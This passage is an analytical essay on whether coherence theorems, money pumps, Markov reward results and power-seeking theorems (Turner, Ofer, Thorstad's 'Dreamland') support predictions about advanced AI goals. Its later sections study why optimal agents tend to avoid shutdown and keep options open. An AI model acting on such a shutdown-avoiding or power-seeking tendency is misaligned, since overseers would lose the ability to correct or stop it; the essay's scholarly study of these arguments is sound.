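At the fourth offer, the agent might either accept the album with a fine or keep the egg. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving it with the album and a fine, which is worse than the album alone, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent takes the album in that situation. The second offer is then a choice between the egg with a two-dollar fine and the album, and the agent might take either. So refusing the first offer risks the two-dollar fine and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg with a one-dollar fine. The agent therefore accepts the first offer and pays a dollar, although it could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

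Thornley's rule also blocks this pump. An agent that has refused the one-dollar fine will not accept the two-dollar fine, and an agent that has refused the album will not accept the album with a fine. An agent that follows the rule can therefore safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He grants that his argument would fail if rationality required this policy, but he denies that it does. When the fourth offer arrives, the album without a fine is no longer available, and he treats the agent's earlier refusal as a sunk cost that should not affect its choice.

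The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent may take refused options into account. An agent with complete preferences and an agent with gaps that follows Thornley's rule both avoid these losses, so the wish to avoid them doesn't settle the question. If Gustafsson is right about separability, gaps are irrational. If he is wrong, his argument for completeness fails, which also undermines his arguments for full transitivity, the stronger forms of independence, and continuity, because they rely on completeness. For continuity, he claims only to have something close to a money pump. His argument against cycles would be unaffected, as would his argument for a weaker form of independence, on which an agent that prefers X to Y never prefers the mixture containing Y after we mix both with the same third lottery.

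### Preferences as a committee

An agent with gaps in its preferences may behave like a group of agents. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but nobody can exploit it. Wentworth models it as a committee that acts only when its members agree unanimously, where each member has a utility function. If one member prefers pepperoni and another prefers mushroom, each vetoes the swap it dislikes. In the egg example, such a committee would never have started trading, because some member would have voted against giving up the egg for the album. The committee's choices also depend on its past, since the pizza it keeps is the one it started with.

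Four years later Wentworth withdrew the claim that such an agent is in the clear. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, because the members of a committee can gain by making a bargain in advance. Suppose that one member of a hospital committee wants only to save children and another wants only to save the old. The committee will receive one of two proposals, each with a probability of one half:

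| Proposal | Children saved | Old people saved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 more | 1 fewer |
| Second | 1 fewer | 5 more |

The committee would veto either proposal. But if the members agree beforehand to accept whichever one comes, they save two more children and two more old people on average. Both members prefer this to vetoing everything, so they adopt the agreement. From then on, the committee treats these proposals like a single agent that values every life equally. As committees make more bargains of this kind, their preferences become more complete.

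This is a stronger argument than the simple money pump, because the committee loses something it wants even though nobody is trying to exploit it. But the loss comes from the veto, which makes the committee refuse every proposal. An agent with a gap between accepting and refusing a proposal is free to accept it. If that agent compared complete plans in advance, it would also see that accepting both proposals is better by both measures than refusing both. It would still have several reasonable plans. On average, accepting only the first proposal saves 2.5 more children and 0.5 fewer old people, while accepting both saves two more of each. If the agent has no exchange rate between children and old people, neither of these plans is better than the other.

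Each of these plans is also what some maximiser would do. An agent that valued all lives equally would accept both proposals, and one that valued a child at more than five old people would accept only the first. An agent with one utility function has to use the same exchange rate the next time it faces such a choice, whereas an agent with gaps could change its rate from one year to the next, provided that the two sets of choices didn't combine into a loss it could have foreseen.

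The bargain also has to hold after the members know which proposal has arrived. If it is the first, the member who cares about the old will want to withdraw. The committee can either keep to its earlier agreement, which again makes its choice depend on history, or replace its preferences with a single utility function. Some gaps may also arise without any conflict between members, because an agent lacks the information or computing time to compare two options.

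### From rational requirement to prediction

Gustafsson argues that rational agents satisfy the axioms, but the argument about AI needs the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will in fact satisfy them. Thornley therefore doesn't have to show that rationality requires his rule. If an advanced agent might well follow the rule, we can't infer from its avoiding losses that its preferences are complete. Gustafsson's point about sunk costs also has less force here, because an engineer could build an agent that records the options it has refused and consults that record, whether or not doing so is rational.

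Levine offers two reasons to expect maximisers in practice. The first is that competition may select for them, because agents with inconsistent preferences lose resources to others. But Levine's example is an agent with a cycle of preferences, and competitors could not drain the resources of an agent that had gaps in its preferences and followed Thornley's rule. Selection would favour completeness only if gaps made agents less effective in some other way, as they do for a committee that vetoes good bargains. The second reason is that developers train most AI agents by reinforcement learning, with an explicit reward function. Levine notes, however, that an agent often does not adopt the reward function as its own goal, especially when it is deployed in conditions unlike those of its training. The commenter who replied to Thornley's post adds that anyone arguing that AI is dangerous also has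 to show that AI systems will have goals at all. The commenter thinks there are plausible arguments for this, but that they don't come from coherence.

The need to avoid sure losses supports assuming a single scale only if we also assume that past offers don't matter. An agent without a single scale can avoid these losses, but it needs some memory of what it has refused or agreed to. A policy that depends only on the agent's present possessions and options can't follow Thornley's rule. We could add a list of refused options to the state, but this would change the set of permutations that Turner and colleagues count.

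## When can a goal be written as a discounted sum of rewards?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone don't guarantee that the value of a history can be divided into rewards for its steps. Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem states what else an agent's preferences must satisfy for this to be possible.

### The fifth axiom

In the theorem, a step t is one observation together with the action that follows it, and t·h is the history that starts with t and continues with the finite history h. The agent has preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories. These preferences satisfy the four axioms and one further axiom exactly when the agent maximises the expected value of a utility function u with

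u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1, and the empty history has utility 0.

The further axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same step t in front of two different futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a number, γ(t), that depends only on t. If a holiday is better than a week at work by 10, and γ(t) is 0.9, then t followed by the holiday must be better than t followed by the week at work by 9.

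Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of lotteries, so that it refers only to preferences. If γ(t) is 1, imagine that the agent has an even chance of each of two histories, and that one of them has to begin with the extra step t. The agent must not care which one, even if it likes one history far more than the other. If γ(t) is 0.5, the odds change to two to one. The agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

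- a 2/3 chance of t followed by A, and a 1/3 chance of B
- a 2/3 chance of t followed by B, and a 1/3 chance of A

It takes only a few lines to get from the axiom to the formula. In terms of utility, the axiom is

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Rearranging gives u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B). So this quantity is the same whatever comes after t, and we can call it r(t). If nothing comes after t, it equals u(t), so the reward for a step is the value of a history containing only that step.

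For a history of three steps, the formula gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is the usual discounted sum only if γ is the same for every step, which is an assumption beyond the five axioms. If γ = 0 at some step, later rewards add nothing to the sum, which is one way to represent the end of a game.

A simpler way to look for violations is to check whether adding the same first step to two futures ever changes which one the agent prefers. Bowling and colleagues prove that, if γ(t) may exceed 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent to a condition from Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh that rules out such changes.

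### A taste for variety

Suppose someone values a single meal of dish A at 1 and a single meal of dish B at 1. They value two different meals in a row, AB or BA, at 3. They value AA and BB at only 1, because the second helping adds nothing. The formula then requires

AB: 3 = r(A) + γ(A)u(B) = 1 + γ(A), so γ(A) = 2

AA: 1 = r(A) + γ(A)u(A) = 1 + γ(A), so γ(A) = 0

No γ satisfies both lines. Letting the discount vary from step to step or exceed 1 doesn't help, because both lines are about the same step. The exact numbers don't matter either. This person is indifferent between A and B at the first meal but prefers B after eating A, so the first meal has changed the preference.

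Adding the last meal to the state solves the problem. With γ = 1, the reward can be 1 for the first meal, 2 for a dish that differs from the last one, and 0 for a repeat. AB is then worth 1 + 2 = 3 and AA is worth 1 + 0 = 1. But γ = 0.5 would also work if a change of dish had a reward of 4. No discount factor worked with the original state, but with the larger state any nonzero γ can produce these values given a suitable reward, so we can't infer from them which γ is right.

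### Discounts that vary or conflict

Pitis (2019) argues in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a constant γ rules out some reasonable preferences. His example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. He assigns a utility to each path and to several routes that involve jumps. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit some of these routes give two others values of −30 and −20, which puts them in the wrong order, and no other constant γ works.

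Danger is one reason for the discount to vary. Suppose a soldier values one future 100 more than another. If he must first spend a year in a safe town, the difference might shrink to 90, a discount of 0.9. If he must first spend a year at the front, with an even chance of survival, it might shrink to 45, a discount of 0.45. We could keep γ at 0.9 by adding death to the states, which again fixes the problem by enlarging the state.

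Pitis allows the discount to depend on the state and the action, and even to exceed 1 on some steps as long as the agent discounts in the long run. He also supports the usual model by showing that, for preferences of this kind, a Markov decision process with a constant γ can give the best policy its correct value. Only inferior policies can get the wrong value. A constant γ may therefore be good enough for an agent that always follows the best policy, but it can give wrong values to the policies an agent tries while still learning.

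A more serious conflict arises when one agent has several objectives with different discounts. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with γ = 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with γ = 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

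| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so they play again. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the four axioms, stay consistent over time, give each objective some influence, and be indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good by every objective. No method of combining objectives meets all these conditions for every choice of discounts. For example, a day's delay multiplies the difference in value between two futures by 0.9 if they differ only in work, and by 0.5 if they differ only in play.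 The fifth axiom allows only one factor for each step, so a combined agent that cares about both work and play can't satisfy it.

Pitis shows that adding one number per objective to the state fixes this. In the example, these numbers could record how much each objective has already been discounted. On the second day, play would then count for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person would start work as planned.

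The repair keeps the agent consistent by giving less and less weight to the impatient objective. In one of Pitis's examples, a household robot serves Alice and her husband Bob. If Alice's γ is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, then after ten days the weight of Bob's wishes relative to Alice's is less than 0.3% of its starting value. Bob might reasonably object, since he is just as impatient on the tenth day as on the first. Pitis also proposes a form of discounting that gives up some consistency over time for fairness between generations. The conflict wouldn't arise if there were a correct discount that everyone ought to share.

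### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Whether a reward function captures a goal also depends on what kind of thing a goal is. A designer could specify a task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies from better to worse, or ranking sequences of states and actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) shows that each of these methods can specify tasks that no Markov reward captures.

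One of them is "always move in the same direction", for an agent on a grid whose state is the square it occupies. If the agent may start on any square, the proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose that some reward makes both "always go north" and "always go east" optimal.
2. Then on every square, going north is a best action and going east is also a best action.
3. So a policy that goes north on some squares and east on others is optimal too, even though it changes direction.

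The proof works for any γ, and Abel and colleagues show more generally that some tasks remain inexpressible even when the discount is chosen along with the reward. This task becomes expressible if the state includes the agent's last direction, with a reward of 1 for repeating that direction and 0 for turning. On a grid of 64 squares, this raises the number of states from 64 to 320, because the last direction has four possible values, plus a fifth for when the agent hasn't moved yet.

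To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that trends like this may depend on the environments they chose. They also found an efficient algorithm that takes any task of these three kinds in a finite environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that there isn't one.

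Some of the counterexamples depend on a questionable idea of a goal. In one, the designer accepts a policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that both policies produce the same histories, so a goal about outcomes can't distinguish them. This reply doesn't apply to the agent on the grid, because a change of direction is visible in its history.

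The standard for capturing a task can also be too lenient. If a task is a single policy with no randomness, we can always make that policy optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for any other action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore mostly require the reward to rank all policies correctly. An agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

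Even on the lenient standard, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The value of random play is the average of the values of the three moves, so if random play is optimal, each move must be optimal too, and the agent could play rock every time. If the state recorded past moves, a reward could favour using each move equally often, but an agent that cycled through the three moves in a fixed order would do just as well as one that played randomly.

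### Risk and several objectives

Someone who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing is averse to risk, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often model this by applying a curve, such as a square root, to the total. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. For a single payment, we could replace the rewards 5 and 11 with their square roots. But for two payments of 5, adding the square roots gives 4.47, whereas the square root of the total is 3.16.

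Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov reward functions rank all infinite sequences of steps in the same way, their totals differ only by a constant and a change of scale. Taking the square root of the total keeps the ranking but changes the totals in a different way, so no other choice of Markov rewards can reproduce it.

Adding a running total to the state removes this limit. The reward for each payment can then be the increase in the square root of the total, which is 2.24 for the first payment of 5 and 0.93 for the second. Skalse and Abate describe a related exception, a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state. They object that writing the reward would require detailed knowledge of that environment, and that the reward would be wrong in any other. A running total largely avoids this objection because the agent can keep one in any environment.

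Some kinds of risk aversion are harder to repair. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose it ranks policies by their average total minus three times the variance, which measures how widely the total spreads around its average. If it always takes the opposite of what it got first, its total is always 1 and its score is 1. If it always takes 1, its average is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25, so its score is 0.75. To take the opposite, the agent has to remember the first number. If the state includes that number, a Markov reward can produce this behaviour.

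But a Markov reward still can't reproduce the whole ranking. The agent prefers a guaranteed total of 1 (score 1) to a guaranteed total of 0 (score 0), but it prefers a guaranteed 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0 (score 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25). These preferences violate the independence axiom, so no utility function over totals matches them, however much we add to the state.

Likewise, only some goals with several objectives can be written as a single reward. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that has several reward functions and ranks policies by the expected total of each. A single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the totals would rank the policies the same way. It cannot, for example, represent an agent that wants to make the lowest total as high as possible.

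Suppose a parent gives one sweet a day to one of two children and wants the child with fewer sweets to have as many as possible. The right choice today depends on who got yesterday's sweet. If the state includes how many sweets each child has had, the parent can get a reward whenever the lower number rises. Now suppose there is only one sweet, and the parent looks at the expected number of sweets for each child. Giving the sweet to either child leaves the other with none, but a coin toss gives each of them half a sweet on average, so the parent prefers the toss. This preference violates independence, which requires a parent who is indifferent between the two children getting the sweet to be indifferent to the toss as well. We could include the fairness of the toss in the outcome, but redescribing outcomes in this way can make almost any preference satisfy independence.

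Goals that limit an average can also violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants as much profit as possible, provided that it expects at most one accident a year. Driving fast yields a profit of 10 and two accidents, and driving slowly yields 4 and none, so the firm prefers to drive slowly. But if there is an even chance that it can't operate at all, driving fast brings an expected profit of 5 and one expected accident, while driving slowly brings an expected profit of 2. Driving fast is now within the limit and more profitable, so the firm's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can violate continuity as well.

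A rule that puts safety strictly ahead of speed also violates continuity, because no gain in speed makes up for even the slightest loss of safety. A defender of scalar reward can reply that a large weight on safety approximates the rule in practice. If safety has a weight of a million and speed a weight of one, the agent will break the rule only when the loss of safety is less than a millionth of the gain in speed.

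### Goals about what could happen

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what is possible and not just what happens. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, so its history may not show whether it could have.

They prove that in any one environment, an ordinary reward function can express such a task. For a robot in a building where some doors lock behind it, the reward could penalise entering rooms it can't get back from. But no single reward function works in every environment, unless the mention of possibility makes no real difference to the task. If someone changes the locks, the list of rooms to avoid is wrong. A longer memory doesn't solve this, because the robot may never have tried the doors.

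The robot needs a map, or a way of estimating where it could go. Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method in which the agent estimates how well it could do at a second task, such as returning to the start, and its reward depends on that estimate. They expect the method to work but have not tested it.

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) claims that we can understand intelligence as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". It says that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and aversion to risk, and it treats methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

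Vamplew and colleagues argue that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. For any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 4 and one of the extreme options scores at least 5, so the compromise never ranks first. If both scores arrive in a single step, the reward could instead be the lower of the two, which makes the compromise best. When the scores build up over many steps, the difficulty returns, and the agent needs to keep running totals.

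Silver and his co-authors are therefore right about risk and time if the reward may depend on such totals, but not in general if it may depend only on the latest step and the original state. Vamplew and colleagues quote them as defining reward as a special scalar observation, which leaves both readings open. The two sides partly disagree about how much of the past the reward may depend on.

Vamplew and colleagues see another advantage in keeping the objectives separate. An agent that learns about each one separately can adapt almost at once when their relative importance changes, while an agent that has only seen the combined number has to learn again. They concede that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal objectives, as animals did under natural selection, but they think it more practical to design them in. They also worry about safety, because Silver and his co-authors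 imagine an agent that becomes highly intelligent through being rewarded for each round pebble it collects, which closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. That danger is a reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't show that a single reward can't describe one.

If an agent has several rewards and its choices satisfy the four axioms, a single utility function over histories can still describe those choices. Having several rewards therefore allows new patterns of choice only if the agent violates an axiom.

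*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions the completeness axiom, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang observes that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as mass or length. If the situation determines which respect matters, we can add it to the state and compare the two. If nothing determines it, adding more information to the state won't establish how to weigh one respect against another. Abel and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes down a Markov reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals.

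### What a larger state costs

Some goals fit the original state, some need a larger one, and others don't fit however much of the past the state contains:

| Goal | What the state must also contain |
|---|---|
| Collect coins that all count the same | nothing |
| Vary one's meals | the last meal |
| Keep moving in one direction | the last direction |
| Combine objectives with different discounts | one number for each objective |
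| Maximise the square root of the total | the running total |
| Raise the lowest of several actual totals | every running total |
| Raise the lowest of several expected totals | no repair: violates independence |
| Put safety strictly before speed | no repair: violates continuity |
| Pursue goals with no exchange rate | no repair: violates completeness |
| Stay able to return, in any environment | a map or an estimate of what is reachable |

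Bowling and colleagues note that even without the fifth axiom, if the other four hold for histories, we can trivially define the reward for each new step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the whole history. These rewards add up to the right total, but the agent may have to remember everything that has happened to it, which a bounded agent can't do.

A goal often needs less memory than this. In his earlier paper, Pitis treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same environment state and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after both. He warns that there may be uncountably many of these new states even if the environment has only finitely many.

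The number of states can grow quickly in ordinary cases too. Suppose a canteen serves ten dishes and someone eats there three times a day for a week. If they only mind having the same dish twice in a row, the state needs 11 values, one for each possible last dish and one for the start of the week. If they mind any repetition during the week, the state has to record which dishes they have already had, which makes 1,024 combinations. If the exact order of all 21 meals matters, there are 10²¹ possible records by the end of the week. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn rewards that depend on the whole history, which is partly why they study only Markov rewards.

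The agent also needs access to the extra information. Bowling and colleagues let a designer calculate the reward from observations the agent doesn't receive. But if a meal-planning program has no record of the last dish it served, its rewards for the same dish will seem to vary at random, and it can't learn to alternate dishes.

An outside observer trying to predict what the person in the canteen will choose faces a similar problem. If each dish had its own reward, the observer would have to estimate ten numbers. If the reward can depend on which dishes the person has already eaten that week, there are 10,240 numbers, and the person eats only 21 meals a week.

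## Does the model say anything if a goal can be about whole histories?

Most of the repairs in the previous section work by adding information about the past to the state. If the state includes everything that has happened so far, it is the same as a history, and the model can represent far more goals. The danger is that the model will then fit any system, including systems that have no goals.

### The twitching robot

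The AI researcher Rohin Shah illustrated this danger with a robot that just twitches. Its twitching maximises a utility function that, given the entire history so far, assigns 1 to the movement the robot in fact makes next and 0 to every other movement. Grace (2021) adds in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the robot could instead want exactly the course of events that will happen, or be indifferent between all outcomes.

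The robot also fits the discounted-sum model. If each movement that matches earns a reward of 1, the robot's total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can exceed. The discount is constant, the values add up and the function never changes. So if states may contain whole histories, the six assumptions together rule out no behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the point to every object in the universe. A stone maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever the stone causes and 0 to anything else.

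Money pump arguments also lose their force. Grace imagines an airline that claims to have pumped money out of a customer by selling them a flight to Paris and then a flight home, when the customer just wanted to visit Paris and come back. Omohundro's traveller might likewise have wanted the taxi rides.

If rewards must attach to states that don't record the past, the model makes testable predictions. Suppose an agent turns left on its first visit to a junction and right on its second, and nothing about the state has changed. According to the model, the agent must be indifferent between the two turns, so a tiny payment for turning left should make it turn left both times. Someone who wants to see both streets would refuse the payment, so the model is wrong about that person.

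The outcomes in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can be states or histories, so an argument from the theorem to a prediction about advanced AI needs a further premise about which outcomes the agent cares about.

### Pressure on conflicting preferences

Grace accepts Shah's construction but denies that it makes coherence irrelevant. She argues that a principle can be informative without ruling anything out, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour. She also argues that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences and beliefs. If the robot twitches because it has several conflicting urges, it isn't getting what it wants, even though an observer may be able to invent a function that its twitching maximises. If the robot can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to.

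In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will come only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. The program may prefer this exact sequence of purchases. But if it just wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards.

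Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each to show that preferences can be real without being visible in behaviour. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

Grace guesses that agents which resolve such conflicts will usually end up close to where they started. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing some particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less, so it will have more effect on the world. She doesn't know how strong the pressure to resolve these conflicts is. In the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, many people still choose inconsistently and violate the independence axiom, even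 though such pressure could have acted on humans for hundreds of thousands of years.

Grace also concedes that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no inner conflict, so coherence gives it no reason to change. The same is true of an agent with consistent preferences about histories, which limits how far her argument supports the discounted-sum model. She expects such agents to be rare, because AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. She may well be right, but that depends on how people build AI systems and doesn't follow from coherence.

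In the discussion below Grace's post on the forum LessWrong, Shah said he had never meant to deny that an agent with goals would benefit from consistency. He rejected the inference from "this system is superintelligent" to "this system cares about things". Grace then distinguished having goals weakly, where outcomes sometimes influence decisions, from having them strongly, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence can push an agent from weak goals towards strong ones, but that inferring weak goals from intelligence needs another argument. Grace summarised the dispute in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, written for her research organisation, AI Impacts, and Shah approved the summary.

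The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Grace's argument needs preferences that are distinct from behaviour, but she suggests that a preference is a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again behaviour. He compared utility to a video game character's health points. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it told doctors which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use. Forecasting what an agent will do in a new situation is probably closer to designing the liver, because the agent's behaviour depends on how it represents the situation.

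### Counting histories instead of states

The count of permutations in the power-seeking results also depends on whether goals concern states or histories. Suppose an agent first chooses "off" or "on" and then presses one of two buttons. If it chose "on", the left button lights a green lamp and the right button lights a red one. If it chose "off", the room stays dark whichever button it presses.

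There are three end states: dark, green and red. Green or red comes first in four of the six ways to rank them, so "on" is optimal for two thirds of the rankings. But there are four sequences of actions: off-left, off-right, on-left and on-right. Of the 24 ways to rank these, 12 put a sequence that begins with "on" at the top. Ranking sequences instead of end states therefore removes the tendency to stay on, although the buttons and lamps work as before.

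An agent could also care about the sequence of lamps it sees. With only one press, this is the same as caring about the end state, but with more presses the results diverge. The table shows how often "on" is optimal:

| What the agent ranks | One press | Two presses | Ten presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end state | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of lamps | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The sequence of actions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

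With ten presses, an agent that is on can see 1,024 different sequences of lamps, while an agent that is off can see only darkness. Goals about histories can therefore make the tendency much stronger if a history contains only what the agent observes. They can remove it altogether if a history also contains actions that had no effect.

Turner reached the same conclusion with a larger example. An agent looks at an image of four black or white pixels and flips one of them at each of 50 steps, but if it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies" and can't influence the image again. If it survives, it can produce about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences of images, but at most 16 final images. So the tendency to survive is far stronger for goals about sequences of images than for goals about the final image. The tendency vanishes for goals about sequences of actions and images together. Turner remarks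 that the best policies for random goals of this kind look like random twitching, as in Shah's robot example.

### A log of every action

A critic who posts as Ofer used this to object to the original theorems. Ofer imagines adding a log to any environment. The log records the agent's actions and affects nothing else. Two different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state, so the diagram of states becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. If each state's reward is an independent random number, every state on the tree has the same power. Ofer found it absurd that adding such a log could eliminate instrumental convergence.

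Turner accepted the mathematics but replied that the log greatly enlarges the set of possible goals, and that most of the new goals are about the log. If we count only the old goals, which ignore the log, the share that favours survival is the same as before. In the lamp example, these goals give off-left and off-right the same value, so the share returns from a half to two thirds.

They disagreed about whether such a log would be strange to find in an environment. Turner called it supernatural because it keeps recording the choices of an agent that no longer exists, which a security camera wouldn't do. Ofer replied that many environments already contain a log. If an environment's laws are deterministic and work backwards, a complete description of the present determines the past, apart from choices between actions that had identical effects. Even in the dark room, pressing the left button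 moves some air and wears down the left spring. A description of every atom would therefore distinguish off-left from off-right, and would be both a state and a history.

This exchange makes it hard to defend the model by insisting that goals concern states, because a sufficiently detailed state can record the whole history. Shah also doubts that the restriction is enough unless the states are very coarse and contain only features that people care about. However, the result of one half depends on letting a switched-off agent keep pressing buttons. If the agent takes no further actions once it is off, only three sequences remain, and "on" is again optimal for two thirds of the rankings.

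Ofer suggested giving simpler goals more weight, since the goals of real AI systems won't be random lists of numbers. Turner wasn't sure that this would bring the tendency back, because some goals about the log are very simple, such as pressing the left button at the third step. He still expected instrumental convergence in practice, because the goals people might give an agent have a lot of structure. In 2023 he added that his analysis of histories was correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals.

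### Dreamland

The count can also change when goals depend only on states, if we model the states differently. Thorstad starts with an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in each room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that at least as many permutations favour Dreamland as favour either room, whatever the discount factor.

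We can see how fast this happens by comparing Dreamland with the room from the earlier example, which leads to three end states. If γ is close to 1 and the agent can stay in whichever state it likes best, a Dreamland with one state is optimal for a quarter of the permutations. The share rises to a half with three states and nine tenths with 27.

Thorstad argues that a defender of the theorems has two possible answers, and that each creates a problem. The first is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then the danger is easy to remove, since we could teach AI systems about Dreamland and they would go there to count sheep. The second is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it means we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of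 states. If the agent treats a million harmless states as one, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

The defender can reply to both answers. The first requires Dreamland to offer more distinct outcomes than everything outside it, which is hard to arrange if Dreamland runs on a computer that is a small part of the world. In reply to the second, the defender can group similar states before counting, both in Dreamland and outside. If Dreamland then counts as one outcome and the room still leads to three, the room is again optimal for three quarters of the permutations. This restores the result, but the result now depends on a judgement about which differences matter to the agent, and the theorem doesn't supply that judgement.

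Thorstad raises a related objection to any argument that judges how likely an agent's values are by counting permutations of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each of these options adds permutations of his values that favour a crime, but the extra permutations do little to make him more likely to be a criminal. How likely an agent is to have certain values depends on how it came to have them.

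### What fixes the states?

Turner answers that the agent's design determines what counts as a separate state. In Pac-Man, most goals would favour dying if the screen after a ghost catches the player counted as five googolplex different states. Turner replies that whether it does is a fact about how the agent encodes its observations, and that it does not. On this view, nothing subjective remains once we know the encoding and how the game works. A critic objected that someone still has to choose the encoding. An agent whose only states were "start", "caught" and "live happily ever after" would have no more options alive than dead. But such an agent would play badly, so the encoding needs enough detail for good performance while keeping the model manageable. The critic thought that most models near an acceptable compromise would probably give similar results about power.

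The theorems may predict nothing about some real systems when their states are encoded in certain ways. Ofer's example was a sales chatbot whose state is the entire text of the conversation. If the chatbot can keep writing after the customer leaves, every state has the same number of continuations, and Turner agreed that no action is then favoured by most goals. If the same chatbot's state instead describes the world, including the customer's bank account and the chatbot's off switch, the tendency may return.

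The right states may instead be the concepts an agent uses when it plans. In the discussion with Ngo, Adam Shimi suggested keeping utility functions but allowing only those that make sense given some assumptions about how the agent thinks. For example, a function that picks out one exact trajectory in a complicated world doesn't look like a goal. Ngo doubted that anyone knows how to translate an agent's concepts into mathematics, and noted that early AI research had tried something similar and failed badly. Shimi thought the task might be easier if the purpose is to understand behaviour rather than to build a more capable system.

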